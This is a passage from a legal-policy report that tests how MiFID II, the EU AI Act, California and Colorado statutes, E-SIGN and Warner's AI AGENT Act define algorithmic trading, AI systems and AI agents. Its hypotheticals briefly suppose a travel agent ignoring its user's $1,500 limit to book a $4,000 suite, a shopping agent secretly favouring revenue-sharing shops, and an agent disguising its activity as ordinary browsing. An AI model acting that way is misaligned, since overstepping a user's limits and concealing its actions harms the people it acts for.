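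The stop-loss is the most debatable of these. If thousands of investors set similar triggers, one fall in price can set off sales that cause another. A regulator mainly worried about such cascades could reasonably classify stop-losses as "covered", although each order is harmless by itself.

A safety device such as the breaker should be treated differently from a trader's tool, partly because waiting for approval makes it less useful. CME's manual halt took only about a minute, but thousands of contracts still traded in that time. The breaker's rule is also public and the same for everyone, whereas a trader's algorithm works for one firm and usually follows a secret strategy. A mistaken halt makes people wait, which can be costly, but it doesn't leave anyone owning billions of dollars of shares they never meant to buy.

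That is a reason to impose different duties rather than none. The events of August 2015 suggest that exchanges should have to use current prices and check how one safeguard affects another. Drafters should also define a safety device by what it does, because traders can describe many tools as protective. A breaker only stops trades, whereas a stop-loss protects its owner from further losses by selling, which can push the price down for everyone else.

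### The EU definition tested

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services and trading venues, has its own definition of algorithmic trading. Britain kept it after leaving the EU, and the FCA Handbook's *algorithmic trading* entry sets it out. Three conditions must hold:

1. There is trading in financial instruments.
2. A computer algorithm "automatically determines individual parameters of orders", such as whether to start an order, its timing, price or quantity, or how to manage it afterwards.
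3. There is "limited or no human intervention".

The definition excludes systems used only to route orders to trading venues, to process orders without determining any of their details, or to handle executed trades.

"Limited" is an unclear threshold by itself, but a separate EU regulation defines it in a provision that Britain also kept. Under Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, human intervention counts as limited or absent if software following preset parameters makes a decision at even one stage of an order, from creating it to sending it to a venue and executing it. This makes the condition much easier to apply, but a person can be heavily involved in a trade that the law treats as having little human intervention.

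The breaker falls outside the definition because it determines nothing about any order. A far more sophisticated breaker would also fall outside it, since the definition depends on the task, not the machine's complexity. MiFID II covers breakers separately by requiring exchanges to be able to halt trading when prices move sharply.

The definition can give a different result for a firm's own safety device. Suppose a firm whose traders enter every order by hand installs software that cancels their open orders when losses reach a limit. Under a literal reading, the software determines how to manage an order after its submission, so the firm might now be engaged in algorithmic trading. The definition would then be over-inclusive, and it could discourage firms from installing the kind of automatic cut-off that Knight lacked.

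Whether the definition covers a stop-loss depends on which computer monitors the price. If the broker's software does so and sends an order when the price reaches the trigger, an algorithm determines when to start the order by following parameters set in advance, which Article 18 treats as making a decision. Finextra's *Don’t be fooled by statistics*, an opinion piece, calls the definition "extremely broad" and questions whether many traders avoid every automatic aid, including stop orders. But if the investor sends the complete stop-loss to an exchange, which holds it until the price falls to the trigger, the investor's side has made every choice before submission. The definition then seems not to apply, although the same shares go on sale at the same moment.

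The execution algorithm clearly counts as algorithmic trading in Europe because it chooses the timing and quantity of each smaller order. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2022) has confirmed that splitting orders or automatically redirecting their unfilled parts goes beyond routing. Knight's system would therefore have counted too, even though Knight called it a router.

If SMARS had only passed whole orders to exchanges, the exclusion for routing would have applied. Knight could still have made the same kind of mistake, because its losses came from repeated orders, not from poorly chosen prices or times. The exclusion therefore makes the definition too narrow by leaving out pure routers. Supporters of the exclusion could reply that a pure router leaves every important choice to people, and that brokers already have general duties to control their systems.

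### A trading agent and the 2026 guidance

A language-model agent that trades without approval easily meets the definition, since it determines every detail of its orders and nobody intervenes. It fits Article 18 less well, because it probably does not follow "pre-determined parameters", a phrase that suits conventional software with fixed rules. A user might tell the agent only to "grow my savings without much risk", and the model would work out its own criteria as it went along. The mismatch does not matter while the agent acts alone, because there is no human intervention on any reading.

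Whether the user approves each order could matter. Without Article 18, the tester has only the word "limited" to go on, and a user who can reject any trade arguably intervenes a good deal. Recent guidance suggests that such trading would still be covered. On 26 February 2026, ESMA (2026) issued a briefing to help national regulators supervise algorithmic trading more consistently. According to the text RegAlert reproduces, trading can be algorithmic "even if a human would intervene", as long as an algorithm determines any detail of the order for purposes other than routing or handling completed trades.

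The briefing isn't binding, as the law firm Macfarlanes notes, so this conclusion could change without an amendment to the law. MiFID II and its technical standard do not mention AI, but according to Macfarlanes, ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in their annual self-assessments. Linklaters, another law firm, says a trading system that also meets the AI Act's separate definition must comply with both laws.

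It is unclear whether trading is algorithmic if the agent only recommends a trade and the user types the order into a broker's website. The agent has suggested every detail, but the user may have changed some of them, and no computer has sent anything to the market automatically. The 2015 draft of *RTS 6* would have exempted systems from testing if they made only the investment decision and left people to execute the order by hand, but this exemption did not settle whether such trading was algorithmic.

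| Test case and mode | Intended answer | Verdict under MiFID II | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide breaker, automatic halt in shares | Not covered | Not covered | Match |
| Stop-loss, held by the broker's software | Not covered | Covered | Over-inclusion |
| Stop-loss, held by the exchange | Not covered | Not covered | Match |
| Execution algorithm, splitting a large order | Covered | Covered | Match |
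| Pure order router | Covered | Not covered | Under-inclusion |
| Language-model agent, trading alone | Covered | Covered | Match |
| Language-model agent, approval for each order | Covered | Covered, relying on guidance | Match |

Meeting the definition doesn't always create duties. MiFID II imposes its algorithmic trading duties mainly on investment firms. A private investor who runs an agent at home could therefore be trading algorithmically without having to test the agent or keep a way to shut it off.

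### Regulation AT and rules based on market access

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, proposed a different definition in Regulation AT in 2015 and withdrew the rule in 2020. The definition listed the choice of trading venue among the details a computer might determine, so it would have covered a pure router on a futures exchange.

Regulation AT also avoided the word "limited", exempting an order only if a person had entered every detail by hand and left no further discretion to a computer. It would have covered the language-model agent even if the user approved each order, because the agent fills in the details. If the user retyped the agent's suggestion, the order would have been exempt, even if the user copied it without thinking. This test is clearer than Europe's, but who types an order can be a poor guide to who decided on it. A stop-loss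 held by a broker would still have been hard to classify, because it is debatable whether software that applies a fixed trigger has any "discretion".

After withdrawing the proposal, the CFTC adopted principles that require futures exchanges to prevent and limit disruptions from electronic trading in general. Applying them doesn't require deciding whether a particular order was algorithmic.

The SEC's case against Knight took a similar approach. The rule that Knight broke applies to brokers with direct access to the market and requires controls that block erroneous orders and orders above set financial limits. It covers both a pure router and a language-model agent, because any order passing through the broker's connection can do damage. Such a rule is less useful against an agent that slowly loses its owner's savings on bad investments through small, valid orders.

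## The OECD and EU definition of an AI system tested

A European firm that trades with software also has to determine whether that software is an "AI system" under the EU's AI Act. This depends mainly on whether the system "infers" how to produce its outputs, and very little on how much a person intervenes. The word "infers" doesn't appear in any of the weapon or trading definitions.

### The wording and its elements

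The OECD first defined an AI system in 2019 and revised the definition in November 2023. Article 3(1) of the AI Act follows the revised version closely. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split the article into seven elements. The table shows these elements beside the wording on the OECD's website.

| Element | EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | OECD, 2023 revision |
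|---|---|---|
| Machine | "a machine-based system" | Same words |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" |
| Adaptiveness | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Systems also vary in adaptiveness |
| Objectives | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Same words |
| Inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Same words |
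| Outputs | "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Same words |
| Environment | Outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Same words |

The EU definition makes autonomy a condition. The OECD mentions it only in a separate closing sentence, which says that AI systems vary in autonomy but doesn't require any particular level. Neither text requires adaptiveness, which recital 12 of the Act describes as the ability to learn while in use. The OECD's 2019 version did not require inference and covered systems that could "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for human-defined objectives.

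Any fault in this wording spreads easily because other definitions use similar language. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds "varying" autonomy, or something close to it, in texts from UNESCO, the Council of Europe, South Korea, China, the US standards institute NIST and the international standards body ISO.

The EU definition has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission approved draft guidelines on it four days later and formally adopted them on 29 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the definition authoritatively. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to the definition in Article 3(1). The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*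 (May 2026) refer readers to the 2025 guidelines for the meaning of "AI system". The 2025 guidelines are therefore still the ones to test in December 2026.

### Autonomy excludes almost nothing

Recital 12 explains "varying levels of autonomy" as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to operate without human intervention. The Commission reads this as excluding only systems designed to work "solely with full manual human involvement". A system that needs a person to supply every input still qualifies if it then produces an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly.

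A pocket calculator passes this test because it works out the answer itself, even though a person types in the numbers. A crane that moves only while its driver holds a lever would fail. Elsewhere the Commission asks for "some reasonable degree" of independence. "Reasonable" would be unclear on its own, but the examples show that the threshold is low.

*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) observes that this idea of autonomy is closer to automation. Even a toaster would satisfy it. Whether an operator must approve each Aegis launch matters greatly under the ICRC's weapon definition but not under this one, because Article 3(1) lists both recommendations and decisions as outputs. Aegis produces a recommendation when approval is required and a decision when it is not.

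### What counts as inference

Phalanx infers a missile's path from a series of radar measurements, in the ordinary sense of "inf
er". If inference in that sense were enough to meet the definition, almost any program that calculates something from data would be an AI system.

The Commission avoids this result by reading "infers how to generate outputs" as referring mainly to how people build a system. Recital 12 lists two kinds of technique that let a system infer. In machine learning, a program learns from data how to achieve an objective. In "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", a program draws conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded. Early medical expert systems worked this way, reasoning from a patient's symptoms to a diagnosis using knowledge their developers had recorded from a range of doctors. The recital excludes simpler software that runs on "rules defined solely by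 natural persons to automatically execute operations".

The guidelines leave out four kinds of system:

- **Aids to mathematical optimisation.** One example is a learned model that approximates the behaviour of clouds inside a physics-based forecast. Another predicts network traffic so that a satellite operator can share out bandwidth.
- **Basic data processing.** This includes spreadsheets, database queries and charts of past sales.
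- **Classical heuristics.** The example is a chess program that searches ahead and scores each position with a formula, without having learned from data.
- **Simple prediction.** A program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average belongs here.

These exclusions are hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that enable inference, yet the excluded chess program works by searching. It also lists sorting and matching among the operations a knowledge-based system can use to "reason", yet treats a database that sorts and filters records as basic data processing. The recital was supposed to exclude systems that follow rules written by people, but an expert system does this too. Presumably an expert system differs because it chains its rules together to reach conclusions nobody listed in advance,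 but the guidelines don't specify how much chaining is enough.

Two of the criteria would be strange in any definition. For optimisation aids, the Commission treats use "for many years" as a sign that a system only does basic data processing. Read that way, a technique could stop counting as AI because it had been in use for a long time, which is the habit McCarthy complained about. The Commission also excludes simple prediction systems because a basic statistical rule could match their performance. Taken literally, that would also exclude a large neural network trained so badly that it did no better than predicting an average.

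The computer scientist Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the entry on the OECD text in the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, thinks "infers" was a poor choice because in everyday use it suggests thought, which encourages people to imagine that the machine has a mind. Mitchell also argues that the definition excludes rule-based programs that people have long called AI, such as the early chatbot ELIZA, and includes conventional weather forecasting, which few people would call AI. Both complaints are hard to maintain on a single reading of "infers", since the forecast also comes from equations that people wrote. But this supports Mitchell's wider objection to the word, because a careful reader can take it to mean either calculating an answer or learning how to calculate one, and the OECD's sentence doesn't specify which.

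### The military exemption and the intended answers

The AI Act does not apply to purely military weapons, because Article 2(3) exempts AI systems in so far as people sell or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This report therefore uses the weapons below only to test the wording of the Act's definition. Because of the word "exclusively", a company that also sold a drone's image-recognition software to the police could not rely on the exemption for those sales.

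Testing the wording is still useful because drafters copy definitions, and a government that wants to limit a weapons treaty to AI might well propose this one. For the weapons, the intended answers are the ones already recorded for two purposes, preventing unlawful attacks and controlling new technology.

The civilian systems need to be judged against a similar pair of purposes. Article 1 of the EU AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights "against the harmful effects of AI systems". This wording does little to help decide which systems to cover, because it uses the term that needs defining. If the purpose is to prevent such harm, the technique behind it should not matter. Recital 12 suggests the narrower purpose of controlling a technology that differs from traditional software because people did not write out its behaviour in full.

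- The market-wide circuit breaker, in its automatic mode for shares, should not be covered for either purpose. It follows a published rule and threatens nobody's health or rights.
- A trading algorithm that has learned from past prices when to buy and sell should be covered if the purpose is to control new technology. If the purpose is to prevent harm, it should not, because the main danger is to markets, and MiFID II deals with that.
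- A language-model agent that reads job applications and sends out rejections should be covered for both purposes. It can shut people out of work unfairly, and nobody wrote the rules it applies. This agent is the modern control case, alongside the V2U drone.

### The verdicts

The contact mine does not meet the first element of the definition, that a system be "machine-based". According to the Commission, this means the system must be "computationally driven", and the mine's trigger, a glass tube that breaks against a hull, performs no computation.

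Phalanx is computational and meets every element of the definition except inference. It extrapolates a target's path and compares the target's speed with two limits that the crew can adjust. People wrote all of those rules, and the gun has nothing resembling a store of expert knowledge, so it falls outside the definition.

Aegis is harder to classify. If its programmers based the ranking of threats on what experienced naval officers look for, it resembles a medical expert system that ranks diagnoses. It also resembles software that runs on rules defined solely by people. The guidelines support either description, so the text does not settle whether Aegis is an AI system in either mode.

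The Harpy raises the same difficulty, because it matches each radar signal against a library of hostile ones. A lawyer arguing that the Harpy is an AI system would call the library a knowledge base and note that the Commission lists matching as a form of reasoning. An opposing lawyer would call the same process a database filter.

If the V2U drone works as reported, it is an AI system, whether or not it keeps learning in flight. The Commission gives image classifiers trained on labelled pictures as a standard example.

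The circuit breaker compares an index with three fixed numbers, which is basic data processing and so excluded from the definition. The price bands for single stocks use a five-minute average, but the exclusion for simple prediction seems to fit them well. The learning algorithm meets the definition even if its owner freezes it after training. The recruitment agent also meets it, because language models are among the Commission's examples of machine learning, and it would still do so if a manager approved every rejection.

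| Test case and mode | Intended answer: preventing harm | Intended answer: controlling new technology | Verdict with recital 12 and the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact mine, moored and armed | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Aegis, approval for each launch | Not covered | Not covered | Cannot be settled |
| Aegis, full automatic mode | Covered | Not covered | Cannot be settled |
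| Harpy, after launch | Covered | Not covered | Cannot be settled |
| V2U, reported mode | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Market-wide breaker, automatic halt in shares | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Trading algorithm, learned from past prices | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Language-model agent, rejecting job applicants | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Article 3(1) makes no outright errors in these tests when judged as a definition of new technology, though it leaves three cases undecided. It does worse as a rule against harm, because it wrongly excludes the contact mine and Phalanx and wrongly includes the trading algorithm. Paragraph 25 of the Geneva text worked better as a rule against harm than as a definition of new technology. A treaty that used the EU wording would cover the V2U but not Phalanx, despite the gun's accidents.

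Deleting one element of the definition at a time shows which elements affect the verdicts. Without the autonomy element, every verdict in the table stays the same. The adaptiveness element can't exclude anything, because a system "may" be adaptive but doesn't have to be. Without the inference element, the definition would cover Phalanx, Aegis, the Harpy and the circuit breaker, and would exclude only the contact mine.

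### Two loan programs with the same formula

Comparing systems that do the same job can help show where inference begins. Suppose a bank scores each loan applicant with a short formula. It adds two points for every year in the current job and one point for every €1,000 of income, and subtracts 15 points for each missed payment. Applicants need at least 40 points for approval. Someone with five years in the job, an income of €36,000 and one missed payment gets 31 (10 + 36 − 15), so the bank refuses the loan.

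At one bank, a credit manager chose these weights from experience. People defined all the rules, so the program is not an AI system. At a second bank, a computer fitted the weights to thousands of past loans using logistic regression, a standard statistical method for finding the weights that best separate repaid loans from defaults. The resulting weights happened to be the same, so both banks will refuse the same people for the same reasons.

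Whether the fitted formula counts as an AI system under the guidelines depends on one ambiguous sentence. It excludes systems used "to accelerate and approximate traditional, well established optimisation methods", and gives linear and logistic regression as examples of such methods. This could exclude regression models themselves, or only systems that speed them up. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* works out what follows from each reading. If regression models are excluded, the capability to infer must require more than fitting parameters to data within a structure people fixed in advance. If they are not, systems that do only this may already be able to infer.

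Changing one fact at a time gives the following results:

- The manager studies a table of past defaults and raises the penalty for a missed payment from 15 points to 20. Data influenced the rule, but a person still wrote it, so the program stays outside.
- A computer sets the weights in a formula that the manager designed. The text does not settle this case.
- A computer trains a neural network that works out for itself which combinations of facts predict default. The network is an AI system.

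The definition is harder to apply if an employee at the second bank copies the fitted weights into a new program that matches the first bank's line for line. If the fitted formula was an AI system, the copy probably is too, because the Commission looks at how a system came to have its rules. A court could not tell the two programs apart by comparing them, so it would need records of where the numbers came from. By Schuett's standard, a criterion is impracticable if it depends on evidence a court may not have.

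### Technique, harm and the risk categories

The loan formulas are an argument against defining AI systems by technique. An unfair refusal harms an applicant equally whether a manager or a computer chose the weights. Knight Capital's router caused the firm's losses without using machine learning.

The distinction has a reasonable defence. When people write a rule, someone can read it and explain a refusal, whereas a neural network may treat applicants differently for reasons its developers never noticed. Some duties, such as checking training data, make no sense for a program that had none. But this argument concerns systems that people cannot easily inspect, and the technique used to build a system is an unreliable way to identify those. A regression with three weights is easy to read, while even the people who work on a hand-written program with 10,000 interacting rules may be unable to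 understand it.

Defenders of the Act also reply that its risk categories, more than its definition of AI, limit what it regulates. The Commission says that the vast majority of AI systems face no duties under the Act. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts and toys, or if it is intended for a listed use, such as employment decisions, credit scoring or insurance pricing. In Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On “AI systems”*, lawyers from Linklaters call the Act "inch wide; mile deep". They concede that the guidelines leave a large grey area, but consider the question of whether a system counts as AI largely academic outside the regulated uses. Within those uses, they expect the technology will often be sophisticated enough to be clearly AI.

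The 2026 amendments support this reply. To relieve some manufacturers, legislators changed the definition of "safety component" and left the definition of "AI system" alone. According to the European Parliament, the new wording covers only systems likely to affect the health and safety of people or property. The amendments also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

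The Act's risk categories deal well with over-inclusion. The learning trading algorithm is an AI system, but trading isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so the label places little burden on its owner under this Act. The categories can't correct under-inclusion, because they apply only to systems that already meet the definition. The European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines confirm that a system must qualify as an AI system before it can be classed as high-risk. The manager's loan formula doesn't qualify, so it can't be high-risk even though credit scoring is on the list.

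Credit scoring also counts against the lawyers' expectation that regulated uses will involve obviously sophisticated technology, since a short formula can score applicants. A lender might even go back to a hand-written formula to avoid the AI Act's duties. Data-protection and consumer law would still protect its applicants, but they would lose whatever the Act adds, and the lender's decisions might be no fairer than before.

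### American statutes with and without the OECD wording

California borrowed the OECD's revised text in 2024. Its definition covers an "engineered or machine-based system" that varies in autonomy and can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". The definition appeared in 13 sections of the state's codes within 18 months of taking effect, according to *SB 1106* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI agents.

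The committee argues that a basic definition should be broad because legislators can narrow it in a particular law more easily than they can widen it later. It also wants definitions to depend on what a system does, not how it does it, so that businesses and courts needn't examine technical questions of design. The word "infer" fits that aim badly because it can make coverage depend on how a formula was produced. California's definition has no equivalent of recital 12, so "infer" could mean either calculating an output from an input or learning how to calculate it. The fitted formula is covered under both meanings, but the manager's loan formula is covered only under the first.

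Colorado used similar wording in a 2024 law on AI and consumer protection. Rumman Chowdhury, who wrote about that law for Cavello and colleagues, reads it as covering systems with inferential capabilities "whether rule-based, statistical, or driven by machine learning". The Commission reads nearly the same words as excluding most rule-based systems, so two jurisdictions with similar definitions can regulate different software.

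In US federal law, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 bases its definition on the OECD's 2019 version and adds that AI systems perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into models automatically and use "model inference" to formulate options. Phalanx arguably does all three when it builds a track from radar returns and picks what to shoot. The definition in the 2018 defence act, which gives five alternative descriptions and is not based on the OECD's, also remains in use.

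Colorado has since abandoned the OECD approach. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises an act that repeals and replaces the 2024 provisions. According to the National Law Review, the governor signed the act on 14 May 2026, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and it avoids the term "artificial intelligence". The act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers technology that processes personal data and "uses computation to generate output" that helps someone make a decision about an individual. It excludes calculators, databases and firewalls, among other things. The definition is so broad that it needs some of these exclusions. Without the one for calculators, a landlord who used a calculator to compare an applicant's income with the rent would be using regulated technology.

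| Test case | EU AI Act, with guidelines | California | Colorado, 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan formula, weights chosen by a manager | Not covered | Cannot be settled | Covered |
| Loan formula, weights fitted by regression | Cannot be settled | Covered | Covered |
| Loan scoring by neural network | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Market-wide breaker, automatic halt in shares | Not covered | Cannot be settled | Not covered |
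| Language-model agent, rejecting job applicants | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Colorado's new wording treats all three ways of scoring a loan alike. It also excludes the circuit breaker, whether or not the breaker performs inference, because a stock index contains no personal data. The wording can do this only because the law is limited to consequential decisions about individuals. The law would probably not cover a factory robot that crushed a worker's hand, however the robot had learned to move.

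## Definitions of AI agents tested

The EU definition of an AI system does not depend on whether a person approves each output, but definitions of AI agents often do. Many require "limited" or "minimal" human supervision, usually together with a goal, planning, several steps or the use of tools. These definitions are intended for software that shops, writes code or handles customers' complaints, so testing them against the old weapons is mainly a check on their wording. If a definition meant for a shopping assistant also describes a naval gun, it probably omits an element that its drafters took for granted.

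The older test cases are Phalanx in automatic mode, Aegis in two modes, the Harpy, the market-wide circuit breaker, and an execution algorithm that follows hand-written rules to buy 100,000 shares over a day. The modern control cases use one language-model agent in two modes. In both, a user asks it to book a trip on a large travel site for less than $1,500. In unsupervised mode, the agent searches, chooses and pays by itself. In approval-seeking mode, it proposes each search, click and payment and waits for the user to agree.

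The rules tested below have different purposes, but the intended answers are nearly the same for all of them:

- The weapons and the circuit breaker should not be covered. None of them makes a contract, acts for a consumer online or does an organisation's office work.
- The execution algorithm should be covered by a law on electronic contracts, because it buys shares with nobody reviewing each purchase. The other rules should leave it out, since financial regulators already supervise it.
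- Both language-model agents should be covered. Approval is weak protection for a user who can't tell how the agent arrived at its proposal. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a developer who configures a shopping agent to favour shops that share revenue, through instructions the user never sees.

### The "electronic agent" of 2000

The E-SIGN Act, a US federal law of June 2000, keeps electronic contracts and signatures valid. It defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or similar automatic tool that independently starts an action or responds to "electronic records or performances". The tool must do this at least partly "without review or action by an individual at the time".

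The law firm Baker McKenzie thinks this definition is broad enough to cover modern AI agents, and the unsupervised agent plainly meets it. So does the execution algorithm, which starts each order by itself. The circuit breaker also meets it, because it responds to electronic records (index values) by halting trading. CME's manual halt in March 2020 would not, because staff acted at the time. Phalanx and the Harpy qualify too, since firing a gun is an action and the definition does not mention contracts or commerce.

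The definition also covers machines that wait for approval, because it applies even if only part of what they do goes unreviewed. The approval-seeking agent reads web pages and drafts its next proposal alone, just as Aegis tracks and ranks aircraft alone before an operator approves a launch. The phrase "at the time" also helps by specifying when a person's involvement counts, which the Geneva text on weapons leaves open.

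The definition is over-inclusive in five of the eight test cases: Phalanx, both modes of Aegis, the Harpy and the circuit breaker. Baker McKenzie explains that under the Act, nobody may deny a contract legal effect "solely because" an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The over-inclusions do no harm, because this rule never applies to a gun, which is not used to make contracts, and it imposes no duties on the owner of an electronic agent.

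A narrower definition would work less well for this Act. If it required an electronic agent to plan, a supplier could argue that the Act no longer protected orders placed by a simple restocking program.

The broad definition still leaves courts to decide the harder question of whether a contract made by software is attributable to its user. Suppose the travel agent ignores the $1,500 limit and books a suite for $4,000. The contract with the hotel does not fail merely because software made it, but a court could not use any definition of "electronic agent" to determine whether the booking is attributable to the user. The same definition would cause serious problems in a law that required owners to register their electronic agents, because every exchange would have to register its circuit breaker.

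### California's two definitions of "agentic AI"

California came close to defining AI agents in 2026. FastDemocracy's *Data brokers* (2026) records that the state Senate passed SB 1106 by 39 votes to none on 19 May. At that point the bill dealt with companies that sell personal data. Its author, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, added a definition of "agentic artificial intelligence" in June, so the Senate had not voted on the definition when it passed the bill.

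The bill would have had little direct effect. It required the state's emergency office to consider agentic AI when advising on threats to infrastructure, and a later amendment added agentic AI to an annual inventory of the software that state agencies use. The definition mattered more, because the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected it to appear in other statutes. At the committee's hearing on 1 July, Cabaldon agreed to replace the definition.

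| Element | Version of 11 June | Version of 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | "Stochastic artificial intelligence" | "An artificial intelligence system" |
| Goals | "Multistep or abstract objectives", which it breaks up or delegates | "Multistep or abstract goals", which it breaks up or delegates "independently" |
| The user's consent | It "may" change its behaviour based on outcomes instead of consent | It adjusts its behaviour "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent" |
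| Actions | Carries out tasks, runs code, uses tools, buys things or enters accounts | "Can act in the world", with similar examples |
| Reaching beyond its own network or command shell | Required | Not required |

Both versions exclude a system that only responds to direct prompts and has no access to an outside network or a command shell, an interface that lets a program give a computer commands.

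The committee called the June definition "neither simple nor broad" and quoted three objections from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. The first concerned the word "stochastic", which describes a system whose output depends partly on chance. The group said the word fits today's language models but may not fit later agents, and that a regulator would have to prove how stochastic a product was. The second objection was that a system needed every listed capability to qualify. The third was that details such as network access could soon be out of date.

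The test supports these objections. The word "stochastic" excludes all the older systems, as intended, but for a poor reason. Adding a random number generator to vary the size of each order would make the execution algorithm stochastic but no more of an agent. A developer can also remove most of the chance from a language model's output by setting it always to choose the most likely next word. The requirement to reach an outside network is worse, because an agent confined to a benefits office's own network could cancel thousands of payments and still fall outside the June definition.

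The July version clearly covers the unsupervised agent. It does not cover Phalanx, the Harpy or the circuit breaker, because each repeats a sequence set by its engineers and never breaks a goal into tasks. Whether it covers the execution algorithm is less certain. The algorithm divides one large purchase into many small ones, adjusts to the results and makes the purchases, and the bill lists making purchases as an example of acting in the world. Aegis similarly divides the defence of a ship into separate engagements. Programmers wrote the rules for dividing the work in both cases, and "independently" could mean either without the user or without such rules. California's word "infer" is also unclear, so it is doubtful whether either machine is an AI system at all.

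The July definition is narrower than the June definition it replaced, because it requires agentic AI to be able to act without the user's consent, whereas the June text said only that it "may" do so. The approval-seeking agent still qualifies, because the July definition uses "can" and the agent's user could switch approval off. But if a company sold a version that could never act without approval, only the July definition would exclude it. The committee's analysis doesn't mention this change, which was probably an accident. The July text also contains a more obvious mistake, as its last example of acting in the world is "operating outside its own", with no noun after "own".

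Two other proposals in the analysis give different results. The committee sketched its own definition, which covers agents that work "autonomously or semi-autonomously". The word "semi-autonomously" would include the approval-seeking agent even if the approval requirement were permanent. The Center for AI and Digital Policy proposed a list joined by "or", but limited it to AI "with multiple coordinated AI agents". That would exclude both language-model agents tested here, since each works alone. An OECD research paper of February 2026 makes a similar distinction, using "AI agent" for a single system and "agentic AI" generally for several working together.

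The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved the amended bill by 12 votes to none, but the Appropriations Committee held it on 13 August. The bill appears to have failed, because the legislature's two-year session has since ended.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act exists in two versions, so some accounts call it a discussion draft and others a bill. Warner published a draft for comment on 29 June 2026. He introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). It was still pending there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described it later that month. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

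The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would require large online platforms to let people use agents from other companies, and would oblige those agents to serve their users' interests. The June draft defines a "custodial user agent" rather than an AI agent. This is "a software-based agent that is expressly authorized by a user" to deal with a large online platform on the user's behalf. The authorisation must work in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". Accounts of the introduced bill use the same term and the same four adjectives.

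This definition depends on a relationship between a user, a program and a platform. It doesn't require a goal, a plan, steps or a minimum level of autonomy. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, explain that "agent" has long had separate meanings in computing and in law. Computer scientists use it for something that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions that should score well on some measure, while lawyers use it for someone who acts for another person, with that person's consent and under their control, and can change that person's legal position. Warner's draft uses the legal meaning.

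The definition sorts the test cases well. It excludes Phalanx, Aegis, the Harpy and the circuit breaker because no user has authorised them to deal with an online platform. It also excludes the execution algorithm if a broker runs it on an exchange. It covers both language-model agents, whether or not the user approves each step. The definition doesn't require artificial intelligence, so it would also cover a simple program that an investor authorises to buy shares through a very large brokerage app. That seems right for a law about loyalty, because a simple program can also favour its maker over its user.

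The draft wrongly counts people who run an agent for themselves as providers. Providers must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before their agents use a platform's new interface, so someone who wrote a short script to check ticket prices through that interface would have to register. Protecting users from disloyal agents is little reason to cover a person who is both provider and user, although protecting the platform's security may be some reason.

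A more serious problem is that the draft makes the four adjectives, which are conditions of good behaviour, part of the definition. A program that conceals what it is doing, or that holds unlimited authority over an account, is not a custodial user agent, so the duties of loyalty and care don't apply to it. Schuett found the same fault in definitions that exclude a self-driving car because it cannot recognise pedestrians. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not deal with agents that take over a user's browser and act "as" the user. According to Baker McKenzie, an online marketplace has already sued the developer of one such agent, which allegedly disguised its activity as ordinary browsing.

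Supporters of the draft could reply that an agent outside the definition gains no right of access, and that platforms may refuse agents whose providers haven't registered. That protects the platform better than the user, who may already have handed over a password. The bill also doesn't establish when an agent's purchase binds its user, so the question about the $4,000 suite remains as it was under E-SIGN.

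The Office of Senator Mark Warner also published a much looser definition in its press release, *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026). It describes an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment, makes decisions and acts "autonomously or according to preestablished rules in pursuit of a defined goal". Every machine in this test meets that definition, as does a thermostat. The definition has no legal force, but a drafter could easily copy it.

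### Singapore's framework

Singapore has official guidance on AI agents but no statute that defines them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contains advice for organisations that use agents, but IMDA cannot fine anyone for ignoring it. The first version dates from 22 January 2026, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The current version, 1.5, was published in May and updated in June.

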